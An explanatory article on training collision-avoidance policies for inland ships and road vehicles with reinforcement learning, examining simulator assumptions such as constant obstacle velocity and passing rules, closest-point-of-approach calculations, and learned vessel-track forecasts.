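# Reinforcement learning for collision avoidance on roads and inland waterways: simplified simulators and transfer to real traffic

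## How a collision-avoidance policy is learned in simulation

Collision avoidance means steering, braking or accelerating a vehicle to keep it clear of other traffic. In an autonomous car or ship, software does this. Engineers can write that software as explicit rules and equations, or they can have a program learn the behaviour through reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that works by trial and error. The program steers a simulated vehicle through simulated traffic, receives a numerical score for what happens, and adjusts itself to raise the score.

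On roads, the main hope is to reduce accidents caused by human error, but on rivers and canals cost matters too. In their survey *Collision avoidance of autonomous ships in inland waterways*, Tran, Johansen and Negenborn (2023) name crew wages as a main obstacle to wider use of inland shipping, which carries only 5.8% of the European Union's inland freight.

The best manoeuvre can rarely be calculated exactly, so practical methods, learned or not, approximate it. *Missing Velocity in Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hart, Waltz and Okhrin, 2021) cites a 1987 proof by Canny and Reif that the problem is NP-hard even for a single robot among polygon-shaped obstacles that all move at constant velocity. Roughly, this means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time once there are many obstacles.

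### One encounter on a river

*2-Level Reinforcement Learning for Ships on Inland Waterways* (Waltz, Paulig and Okhrin, 2023) describes a system trained on randomly generated rivers and tested on a simulated lower Elbe in northern Germany. The controlled vessel is a tanker scaled down to 64 m that travels at about 3 m/s. When it meets an oncoming vessel, that vessel starts 2 to 3.5 km ahead, moves more slowly, and follows a parallel track 200 m to the side.

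The agent is the learning program together with the barge it steers. An obstacle is any other car, vessel or object the agent must avoid, in this case the oncoming barge. At each decision the agent receives a list of numbers called an observation. Four describe the agent's own speed and its deviation from the planned route. Ten give its proximity, in ten directions, to water that is too shallow or to the track of the opposing traffic. Once the other barge comes within half a nautical mile (926 m), seven more numbers describe it: its distance, bearing, heading and relative speed, whether it travels the same way, and the time and distance at the closest point of approach, when the two would be nearest if both kept their speed and course.

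Every 20 seconds, the agent chooses an action, here a number between −1 and 1 that the simulator converts into a heading change of up to 10° to either side. The simulator then moves all the vessels forward and returns a reward, the number that training is meant to maximise over time.

Waltz and colleagues built their reward from five terms. Staying on the route adds at most about 0.26 per step. Large heading changes, closeness to another ship and breaches of the overtaking rules reduce the reward. A collision subtracts about 3.2, about as much as twelve steps of perfect route-keeping can add. The simulator counts a collision well before the ships touch, when the midpoint of the other ship comes within one ship length of the agent's bow or one ship width of its sides or stern. Running aground and crossing the track of oncoming traffic carry the same penalty, so the agent gains nothing by swerving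 all the way across the river to avoid a collision. These numbers don't come from traffic law. The researchers chose the weights by experiment, and different weights would train the agent to steer differently.

An episode is one simulated encounter or trip, from its start to a collision or a set end. In this simulator it lasts 150 steps of five seconds, or twelve and a half minutes, unless the barge strays more than half a nautical mile from its route. Each new episode starts with new speeds and zero to ten other ships. The policy, the learned rule that turns an observation into an action, changes between episodes. It is a neural network, a large formula with adjustable parameters that start out random.

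### What training maximises, and how

A single reward says little about whether a turn was wise. Turning early costs a little now, since the barge leaves its route, and pays off minutes later when the two vessels pass clear of each other. Reinforcement learning therefore looks for the policy π with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards:

J(π) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

R₁, R₂ and so on are the successive rewards, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Waltz and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a collision 40 steps ahead weighs about two thirds as much as one happening now, and a collision 150 steps ahead a little over a fifth. E is the expected value, an average over all the traffic that the simulator might generate. Because policies are scored on this average, one that hits another vessel once in a thousand trips can still outscore one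 that never does, if it keeps closer to its route the rest of the time.

Steering angles form a continuous range, so the program cannot compare every option. Actor-critic methods avoid this problem by using two kinds of network. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the value of an action, which is the discounted sum of rewards to expect if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. A widely used version is TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), which Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) introduced in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*.

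1. The actor proposes a heading change, and the program adds random noise to it so that the barge tries manoeuvres it would otherwise never make.
2. The program stores what happened (observation, action, reward, next observation) in a memory, the replay buffer, and draws a random batch of earlier experiences from it.
3. For each experience it computes a target: the reward received, plus γ times the estimated value of the next action. Two critics supply that estimate, and the program uses the lower of the two. Both critics then shift towards the target.
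4. Every second round, the actor's parameters shift in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.

Steadiness comes from slow-moving copies of all the networks, which the program uses to compute the targets.

The pair of critics corrects for overestimation. A critic's estimates always contain errors, and an actor trained to choose actions with high estimates will favour actions whose values are overestimated. If a single critic wrongly rated a very late turn as safe, the actor would drift towards late turns, and the inflated value would feed into later targets. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that this overestimation arises under mild conditions and measured it in standard test problems. Taking the lower of the two estimates can cause underestimation, but that does less harm because the actor avoids actions with low estimates and so does not spread the error.

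Waltz and colleagues used a variant of TD3 with memory layers that take in the last few observations as well as the current one. TD3 dates from 2018 but remains current, and *HypEMBER* (2026), a paper on learning control policies for families of physical systems, describes it among its methods. In road research, *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covered around 100 papers that use the driving simulator CARLA. More than 80% of them use model-free methods, which, like TD3, learn from experience without first building a model of how the traffic moves.

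### Why the training happens in simulators

Training on a real river would take too long and cause too many collisions. Waltz and colleagues trained the network that controls the rudder for three million steps of five seconds each, which would take 174 days of nonstop sailing in real time. They repeated the training ten times from different random starting points to see how much the results varied. An untrained agent steers at random, and it learns to avoid collisions by having many of them.

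A simulator also lets researchers stage the same situation repeatedly. CARLA, as Delavari and colleagues describe it, simulates towns with lane markings and traffic lights, changing weather, cameras and laser scanners, and the physics of the car, including tyre friction and suspension. In the much simpler environment that Hart and colleagues built in 2021, the agent and obstacles are points moving at constant speeds, and each obstacle may be passed only on one prescribed side. Simple simulators run fast and make it easier to tell why a policy fails, but a policy can adapt only to what its simulator contains.

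### Where the learned part sits

*Two-step dynamic obstacle avoidance* (Hart, Waltz and Okhrin, 2023) divides an autonomous vehicle's software into perception, planning and control. Perception uses radar, cameras or laser scanners to locate the vehicle and everything around it. Planning uses this information to produce a safe path, given as a series of waypoints. Control converts the path into commands for the rudder, propeller, steering wheel or brakes. Planning has two layers, a global route for the whole voyage that ignores moving traffic and a local path for the next stretch that must take it into account. Collision avoidance is part of local path planning, and this is the step most often handled by a learned policy.

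In the Elbe simulation, an ordinary search algorithm can plan the barge's global route before departure. During the trip, a learned planning policy produces a new local path every 30 seconds if other ships are near. It plans this path in a small internal simulation that assumes all other ships keep their speed and course. At each step, it picks a heading change, moves every vessel forward, and saves the barge's new position as a waypoint. A second learned policy follows these waypoints by adjusting the rudder every five seconds. Its inputs include wind, waves, current and water depth.

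In other designs, the policy learns a different part of the task. The road studies in Delavari and colleagues' review include policies that output steering and throttle directly and policies that only pick a manoeuvre from a short list. Some take camera images as their observation, so the network also learns part of perception. The planner for inland vessels in *Safety Aware Autonomous Path Planning Using Model Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) represents the waterway as a grid of free and occupied cells and outputs waypoints.

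Researchers compare learned planners with older methods that do the same job without training:

- Velocity obstacles: the method works out which of the vehicle's possible velocities would lead to a collision if the other vehicle kept its own, and picks one outside that set.
- Artificial potential fields: the method treats obstacles and banks as sources of a repelling force and steers towards the place where the combined force is weakest.
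- Model predictive control: a solver uses a model of the vehicle to find the best series of commands for the next short period, carries out the first of them, and then solves the problem again.

Potential fields and model predictive control each have a known weakness that learning might remedy. According to *Safety Aware Autonomous Path Planning* (2022), potential fields often need many parameters set by hand, sometimes a different set for each situation. Model predictive control requires heavy computation on board, and Tran and colleagues point out that yes-or-no traffic rules can add to it. A learned policy does its heavy computation during training and then needs only a few milliseconds per command. Waltz and colleagues report that their planner kept a minimum distance to other vessels 65% larger, on average, than a potential-field method did, and that their rudder policy strayed from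 the path only 61% as far as a conventional feedback controller. Both comparisons took place in simulation, so they show how the policies perform in traffic and water conditions that the researchers designed.

### Roads and inland waterways

Simplified simulators often model both cars and ships as objects moving across a plane, but in real traffic, drivers and skippers have different ways of avoiding a collision.

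Drivers about to hit the car ahead usually brake rather than steer. In *Steering or braking avoidance response in SHRP2 rear-end crashes and near-crashes*, Sarkar, Hickman and colleagues (2021) examined 286 events recorded by instruments in ordinary American cars, nearly all of them near-crashes. The driver braked in 255 and steered in 31, although a feasible escape path existed in 180. This pattern does not hold in every conflict. In *Looking for an out*, Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) note that swerving becomes more physically feasible as speed rises, and that drivers with very little time tended to swerve in simulated junction conflicts. In their own experiment, where an oncoming car strayed into the driver's lane, drivers reliably avoided a crash when one escape path was fairly certain and typically crashed when the other car's course was hard to predict.

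A loaded inland vessel cannot rely on stopping to avoid a collision. The *European Standard laying down Technical Requirements for Inland Navigation vessels* (2024), from CESNI, the committee that draws up Europe's inland shipping standards, sets maximum stopping distances from 13 km/h. A vessel up to 110 m long and 11.45 m wide is allowed 305 m in still water. Heading downstream in a current of 1.5 m/s, it is allowed 480 m over the ground, and larger vessels and convoys are allowed 550 m. Vessels cover part of that distance before braking starts. In one of CESNI's worked examples, a cargo vessel with a barge lashed alongside travels about 75 m in the 16 seconds it needs to reverse its engines.

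Steering is slow as well. Waltz and colleagues limited turns to 10° every 20 seconds to keep paths realistic, so a quarter turn takes three minutes. At 3 m/s, the barge travels 540 m in that time, more than the full width of the simulated river. Even so, they let their agent change only its heading and never its speed, whereas road vehicles tend to brake first and steer second. They chose course changes because these save fuel and are easier for other crews to see.

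Tran and colleagues describe how shallow water, nearby banks and passing ships change the way a hull responds. These effects have no close counterpart on a dry road. River traffic resembles road traffic in that vessels keep to informal lanes upstream and downstream. Most encounters are therefore head-on or overtaking, and they happen at much closer range than at sea.

Ships can also communicate with each other, which most cars cannot. CESNI's standard covers radiotelephones in the wheelhouse, and the Automatic Identification System (AIS) broadcasts each vessel's position, speed and course by radio. AIS does not transmit what a skipper intends to do next, though skippers can tell each other by radiotelephone. But Waltz and colleagues, like Hart and colleagues in 2023, train their agents for traffic in which nobody communicates.

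## A minimal training environment and its four assumptions

Hart and colleagues built their 2021 environment to answer a narrow question: how much worse does an agent steer when its sensors report the positions of obstacles but not their velocities? (Noticeably worse, it turned out.) They wanted traffic simple enough to isolate that effect and general enough to belong to no particular kind of vehicle. Four assumptions followed:

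1. The agent and all obstacles are point masses, single moving points with no length, width or turning behaviour of their own.
2. The agent's forward speed is constant, and the agent controls only its sideways motion.
3. Every obstacle keeps a constant velocity.
4. The agent may pass each obstacle only on a prescribed side. This is the passing rule.

### State, action and the two versions

Each time step lasts five seconds. At the start of an episode, the program draws the agent's forward speed at random between 1 and 5 m/s. The observation contains the agent's own sideways speed and acceleration, plus four numbers for each obstacle: its distance ahead, its distance to the side, and the differences in forward and sideways speed. The variant with hidden velocities omits the two speed differences.

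The action is a number between −1 and 1 that changes the agent's sideways acceleration by up to 0.005 m/s² per step. This acceleration cannot exceed 0.01 m/s², so the vehicle responds slowly. From a straight course, holding the action at 1 or −1 moves it about 17 m sideways in the first minute and about 440 m in five minutes.

The simpler version, Simple-OA (for "obstacle avoidance"), has two obstacles side by side, 50 m apart, which move sideways together at up to 5 m/s. The agent reaches them after 280 to 320 seconds and has to pass between them. By then the middle of the gap lies within 200 m of the agent's starting line, on either side. The reward is zero until the last step, when it is 100 if the agent is inside the gap and −100 if it is outside. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward for a success 60 steps away is discounted to about 55 at the start, and the algorithm must link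 it to steering decisions made minutes earlier. Even when given the velocities, the versions of TD3 without memory layers did not fully master this task.

Complex-OA has twelve obstacles, six for the agent to pass on the right and six on the left. The observation doesn't include the side, so the agent has to infer it from an obstacle's place in the list, where the first six always belong to the "right" group. Each obstacle gets a random forward speed and a random sideways speed, both between −5 and 5 m/s, so some come head-on, some cross, and some overtake. Once two obstacles of the same group have drawn level with the agent, the program puts the earlier one back into the traffic so that it draws level again up to 300 seconds after the last of its group. On average, the agent meets an obstacle about every 75 seconds.

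Random placement could leave no way through the obstacles, so the program first draws a wandering path that a vehicle with the agent's limits could roughly follow. It then places each new obstacle so that it will be beside this path when the agent draws level with it, typically 100 m from the path and never less than 40 m, with the path always passing on the permitted side. The observation does not include the path, so the agent has to find its own route from the obstacles' positions and speeds.

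The reward at each step depends only on the obstacle with the largest penalty at that moment:

r = −exp(−T²/50) · exp(−d²/50)

T is the time in seconds until the agent draws level with the obstacle, and is negative afterwards. d is the agent's sideways clearance in metres on the permitted side, and is zero anywhere on the wrong side. The penalty is therefore 1 for both a direct hit and a miss by 500 m on the wrong side. On the permitted side, it is 0.14 at ten metres of clearance and about 0.01 at fifteen. Hart and colleagues used time instead of forward distance so that a slow overtaking manoeuvre and a fast head-on pass would count equally.

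### Two and a half minutes of an episode

For example, an agent in Complex-OA heads straight on at 3 m/s while an obstacle 750 m ahead approaches at 2 m/s, so they will draw level in 150 seconds, or 30 steps. The obstacle is 70 m to the agent's left and drifts to the right at 0.6 m/s. Its passing rule is "right", which means the agent must have it on its left when they pass.

The obstacle is on the correct side now, but in 150 seconds it will drift 90 m, to a point 20 m to the right of the agent's line. If the agent holds its course, the obstacle crosses ahead of it and they miss each other by 20 m. The agent still receives the full wrong-side penalty of −0.14, −0.61, −1, −0.61 and −0.14 in the five steps around the pass.

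A well-trained agent would move right at once. One action of about 0.6 in that direction, followed by 29 actions of zero, gives it a small constant acceleration that carries it 35 m to the right by the time it passes the obstacle. It clears the obstacle by 15 m, and the total penalty for the encounter is about 0.03.

If the agent waits 90 seconds instead, the obstacle is still 16 m to its left. With a minute remaining, the agent can move only 17 m at full effort, but it needs more than 20 m, so a violation is already certain. The current positions alone don't show this, which is why the velocities matter so much in this environment. Assuming that they stay constant makes the task tractable because the agent can extrapolate where every obstacle will be.

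### Why make these assumptions

The 2021 paper gives a specific reason for only one of the four assumptions, the passing rule. The others serve the general aim of an environment that fits any traffic, and later papers from the same group add little justification beyond convenience. Hart and Okhrin (2022), in *Enhanced method for reinforcement learning based dynamic obstacle avoidance*, chose straight-moving obstacles for simplicity. In 2023, Hart and colleagues gave the same reason for the constant forward speed, although they let the obstacles follow curved paths.

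Each assumption also has a practical benefit. A point mass needs no hull or tyre model. A fixed forward speed reduces the action to one number and determines when the agent meets each obstacle. With constant obstacle velocities, the closest point of approach can be calculated exactly, whereas in real traffic it can only be estimated.

Researchers can drop some of these simplifications and keep others. Hart and Okhrin let their agent control its forward force as well as its turning, but they surrounded every vehicle with a disc of 3 m radius and counted overlapping discs as a collision. Discs remain common. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) describes training against one other vessel, with a circular protected zone around each vessel.

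The passing rule is meant to avoid either-or decisions in which the agent may get stuck between obstacles. Without it, twelve obstacles allow 2¹², or 4,096, combinations of left and right. In *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control*, Lee, Lee and Yoon (2026) started from a planner that works through such combinations one by one, 16 of them for four obstacles, and trained a network to guess the best one. The best side on which to pass an obstacle depends on its neighbours, because a neighbour can close the gap. In a scene with three blocked gaps, networks without direct information about the gaps between pairs of obstacles steered at a gap, stopped in front of it and stayed there until time ran out. An agent with a constant forward speed can't stop, so the same mistake would end in a collision.

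A related difficulty affects policies that give a single answer per observation. *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a policy copies demonstrations, some of which go left around an obstacle and some right, the average of the two directions leads straight into the obstacle. Their policy, which chooses from a computed list of passages, reached the goal in 96.5% of test cases with familiar numbers of static obstacles, while the best of four learning methods without such a list reached it in 43%. TD3 does not average demonstrations, so the argument applies only in part. But its actor outputs a single steering value and moves it in small steps towards whatever the critic rates higher nearby, which can leave it on the worse side of an obstacle.

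In 2023, Hart and colleagues also used the rule to keep the agent inside the area of interest. Their reward doesn't include a route or destination, so without prescribed sides an agent could get a perfect score by steering away from all traffic. The rule therefore serves two purposes that have little to do with traffic law. Removing it would mean giving the agent a route to follow and having it learn which side to choose.

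### Is it a river, or a road?

Hart and colleagues describe their environment as a general representation of two-dimensional traffic with overtaking rules, and give inland shipping as their example. The passing rule best supports this description. On the lower Elbe, a vessel must normally overtake on the slower one's port (left) side, and vessels meeting head-on generally turn to starboard. But on a river the side depends on the kind of encounter, whereas in Complex-OA it depends on the obstacle's group, so opposite rules can apply to two identical oncoming vessels. Road traffic also prescribes sides for oncoming cars and usually for overtaking, but not for a parked van or a pedestrian. On the road or behind a slow barge, the proper response is often to stay behind, which the agent in Complex-OA cannot do because it cannot slow down.

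The constant forward speed is therefore a much more serious limitation for cars than for barges. The drivers in the near-crashes that Sarkar and colleagues examined mostly braked, and an agent that cannot brake cannot learn the most common emergency response on the road. On a river, the assumption is reasonable for many encounters, since skippers prefer course changes, and 1 to 5 m/s is a plausible range for a barge. It fails where a vessel has to wait, such as before a narrow passage.

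The point mass needs adjustment for both waterways and roads. The tanker in the Elbe simulation is 11.6 m wide, so two such vessels side by side touch when their centre lines are 11.6 m apart. The 2021 reward function gives a penalty of only 0.14 for passing at 10 m, about a seventh of the penalty for a direct hit, even though the hulls would already have collided. For cars, the penalty is too high. Overtaking in the next lane, with about 3.5 m between centre lines, would incur a penalty of 0.78 although nothing dangerous has happened. Rescaling the formula would correct both penalties, but it would not account for a barge needing far more room ahead than to the side.

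Constant obstacle velocity is the weakest part of the claim. In their 2023 paper on the Elbe, Waltz and colleagues, including two of the three researchers who introduced the 2021 environment, describe obstacles that move in straight lines and never react as unrealistic, particularly on inland waterways. The curves in their simulated rivers have radii from 1,000 to 1,400 m. A barge that follows the tightest of them at 3 m/s is about 16 m from its straight-line forecast after one minute and nearly 400 m from it after five. The agent in Simple-OA has to look roughly five minutes ahead. On a road, the same forecast can fail within seconds, when the car ahead brakes.

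The environment also has no banks, although none of the four assumptions mentions this. Waltz and colleagues' rivers are at most 500 m wide, so an obstacle moving sideways at 5 m/s, as some do in Complex-OA, would cross one in at most 100 seconds. Vessels that cross from every direction and have unlimited room to give way resemble traffic on open water more than on a river.

For comparison, Trevisan, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways*, tested a planner that does not use learning on maps of Amsterdam's canals. Their simulations included canal walls, actual hull shapes, traffic rules and vessels that respond to one another. The planner reached every goal in 780 simulated runs without a collision, and did better than a version that ignored how other vessels respond. These simulations have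 little in common with the 2021 environment except that both are two-dimensional and include rules.

The 2021 environment fits roads even less well, and the group seems to accept this, since Hart and colleagues limited their 2023 study to traffic without lanes. The environment is best understood as a model of slow vehicles on open water, where the passing side is fixed for each encounter.

### Training, planning and testing

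When a paper "assumes constant velocity", it may be describing the training traffic, the forecast used by an onboard planner, or the test traffic. The assumptions about these often differ within a single system.

| Work | Traffic in training | Forecast used for planning | Traffic in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart and colleagues, 2021 | Constant velocity | No separate forecast; the policy maps observations to steering | Constant velocity |
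| Waltz and colleagues | Ships that follow the river and mostly avoid others | Constant speed and course | Recorded ship tracks, unaffected by the agent |
| Lee and colleagues | Constant velocity, with rebounds at the walls | Constant velocity | Constant velocity, with different layouts |
| Trevisan and colleagues | No training | Joint forecast for all vessels, with the others' goals estimated from constant velocity | Simulated vessels that respond, then two scaled prototypes outdoors |

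Assumptions about the training traffic limit what the agent can learn. If no obstacle ever turns, the agent is never penalized for extrapolating obstacles' paths in a straight line. Waltz and colleagues avoided this by training their planning agent among ships that overtake properly and turn to starboard when meeting head-on. Each ship had a 20% chance of taking no avoiding action.

Their planner still forecasts straight tracks, but forecast errors do less lasting damage because it replans every 30 seconds. In that time, a barge on the tightest bend strays only about 4 m from the forecast. The later part of each plan is less reliable, and a barge that needs minutes to turn may already be committed to a bad course. Waltz and colleagues note that a better prediction module, or vessels that broadcast their intentions, could replace the straight-line forecast without a redesign of the rest of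 the system.

In a test, the assumption affects the evidence but not the policy. Lee and colleagues' method completed 90 of 100 randomised runs, but every obstacle in those runs moved as the planner predicted, apart from rebounds at the walls. The result shows how well the method chooses which side to pass on, but gives little evidence of how it handles traffic that turns or slows down. Recorded tracks can have the opposite effect and make a method look worse than it is. Waltz and colleagues attribute the rare collisions in their Elbe test to ships that replayed their historical courses and could not give way as a real crew might have done.

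## Obstacles that keep a constant speed and course

If another vessel holds its speed and course, its current position and velocity determine its future path. Skippers and learned policies both summarize that path with two numbers, the time until the closest point of approach (CPA) and the distance at that point. Rule 7 of the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea requires crews to judge whether a risk of collision exists, and these numbers are a standard way to do so.

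### The closest point of approach

Let p be the other vessel's position relative to the agent, and w its velocity relative to the agent, both as arrows on a flat map. After t seconds the relative position is p + wt, and the squared distance between the two vessels is

|p + wt|² = |p|² + 2t(p·w) + t²|w|²

The dot product p·w multiplies the two arrows' forward components, multiplies their sideways components, and adds the results. The expression is a parabola in t, with its lowest point where the slope, 2(p·w) + 2t|w|², equals zero. This gives the time to the closest point of approach (TCPA) and the distance at that moment (DCPA):

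TCPA = −(p·w) / |w|²

DCPA = |p + w·TCPA|

A negative time to the closest point of approach (TCPA) means that the vessels have already passed that point. If both move at the same speed in the same direction, their relative velocity w is zero and the distance between them never changes, so there is no closest point.

Suppose two vessels approach on opposite courses at 3 m/s each. The other vessel is 900 m ahead and 50 m to the side, so p = (900, 50) and w = (−6, 0). Then p·w = −5,400 and |w|² = 36, which gives a TCPA of 150 seconds. By then the 900 m ahead has shrunk to zero and the 50 m to the side remains, so the DCPA is 50 m. Small changes by the other vessel have very different effects:

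| The other vessel | TCPA | DCPA |
|---|---|---|
| holds its speed and course | 150 s | 50 m |
| turns 5.7° towards the agent's track | 150 s | 5 m |
| turns 5.7° away from it | 150 s | 95 m |
| slows to 2 m/s | 180 s | 50 m |

A vessel moving at 3 m/s that turns by 5.7° gains a sideways speed of 0.3 m/s, which adds up to 45 m over 150 seconds. For 11.6 m wide hulls like that of the tanker in the Elbe simulation, that is enough to turn a comfortable pass into a collision. Each further degree would shift the passing distance by about 8 m at this range, and by twice as much at double the range. A change of speed affects only the time of passing in a head-on encounter, but it also affects the distance when courses cross. Two vessels that would collide at right angles after 150 seconds at 3 m/s miss each other by 58 m if one of them slows to 2.5 m/s.

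### Planning again every 30 seconds

The planning policy of Waltz and colleagues assumes that other ships keep a constant velocity, both in its observations and in its planning. The program subtracts the ship domain, the area around a vessel that no other vessel should enter, from each DCPA in the observation, so a value of zero already counts as a collision in the simulator. The onboard simulation that produces the local path moves every other ship straight ahead after each heading change, whatever that ship is actually doing, and recalculates the observation from these simulated positions.

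After 30 seconds the program discards the rest of the path and starts again from fresh data. If no ships are near, it skips the simulation and draws a straight line back to the global route. Waltz and colleagues suggest adjusting the 30-second interval to suit the waterway's shape and traffic density.

Replanning corrects errors that grow slowly. If the vessel in the example turns 5.7° just after a plan is made, it moves only 9 m closer to the agent's line before the next plan. The new forecast has the correct course and a DCPA of about 5 m, with two minutes left. A single 10° turn away from the other vessel then adds about 60 m of clearance, ignoring the time the hull takes to turn. *Visual Trajectory Prediction of Vessels for Inland Navigation* (2025) forecasts vessel tracks from video and shows a similar correction. In one test video, the forecast starts as a straight line and converges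 on the vessel's real track as more images arrive.

Some errors cannot be corrected in time. Waltz and colleagues describe a faster ship that overtakes the agent and suddenly turns to starboard while alongside. Neither the agent nor a human at the wheel could avoid the collision.

River bends cause a subtler problem, because each new plan again assumes that the other vessel will keep a straight course. For example, an agent travels at 3 m/s on a bend with a radius of 1,000 m, and a slower vessel approaches at 1.8 m/s on a parallel track 200 m further out. When they are about 880 m apart, the CPA formula gives a passing distance of 93 m, although they will pass at 200 m if both follow the river. If the vessels swap tracks, the formula gives 273 m. The same bend can therefore produce a false alarm or false reassurance, depending on which vessel is on the outside.

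During training, the simulated ships follow the bends, so the policy can learn to discount misleading CPA values there. In the onboard simulation, however, the other ships sail straight on, so the CPA values are correct for the simulated ships but not for the real ones, which follow the bend. The error shrinks as the vessels approach each other, but a barge may have chosen its side of the fairway by then. Moving each forecast ship along the charted fairway at its present speed would remove much of this error without any learning. It would still miss a vessel that is about to leave the fairway for a harbour, since that plan cannot be inferred from the vessel's present speed and course.

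### A learned forecast of curved tracks

The two-step method that Hart and colleagues proposed in 2023 replaces the straight-line forecast with one learned from data. They first tested it in an environment much like their 2021 one, but with ten obstacles that each follow a straight line plus a deviation. In the stochastic version, the deviation varies randomly, typically by about 30 m for an obstacle moving at 5 m/s. In the periodic version, the obstacle weaves from side to side, by 45 m each way if it moves at 3 m/s.

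The first step uses a recurrent network, which reads a series one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items. From an obstacle's last ten positions, five seconds apart, it estimates the next one. The program feeds each estimate back in as if it were an observation to extend the track by 100 steps, or 500 seconds. Errors accumulate, so the forecast is much better for the near future than for the end of that period. Hart and colleagues found that the network worked far more reliably with changes in position than with the positions themselves.

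The CPA formula does not apply to a curved track, so the program searches for the minimum distance. It moves the agent straight ahead at its present velocity, calculates the distance to the forecast obstacle at every step, smooths the curve so that a weave does not create a false minimum, and takes the lowest point. The result estimates what will happen if the agent keeps its speed and course. Because the search is slow, the program updates the numbers only every 50 seconds.

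In the second step, the policy receives each obstacle's relative position and its estimated TCPA and DCPA. The reward is −1 each time the agent passes an obstacle on the wrong side and zero otherwise. Hart and colleagues call every such pass a collision, even when the agent stays far from the obstacle.

The researchers trained agents with the version of TD3 that has memory layers and with soft actor-critic (SAC), also with memory layers. SAC's policy outputs a probability distribution over actions instead of a single action. Over ten training runs each, agents that received the estimates had roughly half as many collisions as agents that did not, for both kinds of track and both algorithms. When the researchers lengthened the policy's memory from four past observations to ten, TD3 without the estimates learned nothing, while TD3 with them still did much better, though its results varied more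 between runs.

The experiment compared agents given CPA estimates from curved forecasts with agents given no estimates, so it does not show whether curved forecasts beat straight ones. The agents without estimates saw only the obstacles' positions, without velocities or CPA values, and had to infer from a few past positions what the other agents received directly. A third group with the ordinary straight-line CPA would have shown how much of the gain came from the curves. The obstacles also always return to their straight line, so none of them makes the lasting turn that a river bend or a harbour approach requires.

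### Real tracks near Ebeltoft

The follow-up test does include lasting turns. Hart and colleagues extracted 137 AIS tracks from 2021 near the Danish town of Ebeltoft, where vessels have to round a curve between the harbour and the open sea. They enlarged the network and gave it 75 past positions, a little over six minutes of sailing. They also had to add the vessel's absolute position, which they describe as an anchor. A vessel on the straight stretch before the curve shows no sign of turning, so the network can predict the turn only from the vessel's location.

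On 100 randomly chosen track segments, the median forecast error was about 60 m over a horizon of nearly 17 minutes, and half of the errors were larger. An error of 60 m was tolerable in this test, where a collision meant coming within 300 m of another ship. It would matter much more between two river lanes 200 m apart.

The agent, sailing at about 8 m/s, faced one of these vessels head-on, four minutes away, while three other ships moved in straight lines. In half of the episodes, the oncoming vessel was about to turn out of the way, and the agent only had to hold its course. In the other half, the vessel had already rounded the curve and kept nearly straight, so the agent had to turn to starboard. A straight-line forecast fails in the first case because it predicts a collision that the vessel's turn will prevent.

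Agents with the learned forecast reached higher rewards, learned faster, and were more robust to noise added to the positions. Agents without it misjudged the turning vessel more often and collided, even though they knew its speed and heading. This experiment is better evidence for curved forecasts than the earlier one, although here too the comparison agents received no straight-line CPA.

### Will the next vessel behave like the last ones?

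Hart and colleagues state that their central assumption is behaviour stability, meaning that the obstacles the agent meets must behave like those in the forecaster's training data. This was true in the first experiment because the same equations generated both. Traffic patterns on real water change, so the researchers propose retraining the forecaster regularly on new data. They also point out that it outputs a single track with no measure of confidence. The policy therefore cannot distinguish a nearly certain DCPA of 300 m from a guess. The forecaster also does not allow for obstacles that respond to the agent.

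Raisi and Nazarzehi Had (2026), in *Protocol before progress*, compared several learned models with a constant-velocity forecast on one month of AIS data from a region of Danish waters that includes Ebeltoft and one month from the coast around Houston and Galveston. In the Danish data, for vessels that were absent from the training data but sailed in the same waters, the constant-velocity forecast was off by 3.56 km after one hour and the learned models by 2.2 to 2.8 km. The learned models' advantage was largest on tracks that turned.

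In waters that the models had not seen, the ranking depended on how they represented position. When the researchers split the map in two, trained on one side and tested on the other, models that read absolute positions had errors five to eight times those of constant velocity. One of them reached an error of 15 km, but the same model with positions relative to the vessel's last report stayed between 10% better and 18% worse than constant velocity. Absolute positions help a network learn local routes, but a network that has learned them can make large errors elsewhere. The Ebeltoft forecaster uses both absolute and relative positions, so it would probably need retraining for each new stretch of water.

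The 60 m figure also needs some caution because Hart and colleagues do not report holding back any vessels from training for the forecast test. When Raisi and Nazarzehi Had let the same vessels appear in both the training and test sets, the errors of their absolute-position models fell by 23 to 30%, and by more than 60% for the largest model. The size of the reduction would differ for Hart and colleagues' smaller network, but such an overlap would probably lower its error too.

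Published forecasts can also look more accurate than they are, because researchers commonly draw 16 forecasts and score only the one closest to what happened. An onboard system can't choose this way, because it has to act before it knows which forecast was right. Raisi and Nazarzehi Had found that this scoring cut the error of one widely used model by a factor of two to three. Under the same rule, even the error of a constant-velocity forecast with random noise added fell from 3.56 to 2.21 km.

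These errors are for predictions an hour or more ahead, with positions ten minutes apart, whereas a barge has to avoid a collision within minutes. Assuming constant velocity is much more accurate over such short times, and learned models may have a smaller advantage except near bends and junctions. The shape of the waterway seems to be the most useful input to add there. Removing the distances to waterway intersections from the inputs of one model in the comparison raised its error by 22% in Denmark and 12% in the United States. Removing the part that processed neighbouring vessels made no measurable difference, although traffic in these large regions was sparse.

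*NaviAIS* (Gui, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides AIS tracks for open sea, rivers and lakes, together with maps of navigable water and the centre lines of shipping lanes. Its forecaster generates 128 candidate tracks for a vessel and scores them partly by their smallest distance to the forecast tracks of neighbouring vessels. Like the two-step method, it finds the closest approach by searching along curved tracks. On the Rhine, *Reliability comparison of vessel trajectory prediction models via Probability of Detection* (2025) sorted about 2,600 test sequences by whether a vessel was meeting, overtaking or being overtaken by others. This breakdown is more useful for collision avoidance than a single average, because long stretches of undisturbed sailing can dominate the average.

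### Time-to-collision on the road

The time-to-collision is a simpler version of the TCPA for cars in the same lane. It is the gap to the car ahead divided by the closing speed, and it also assumes that both cars keep their speed.

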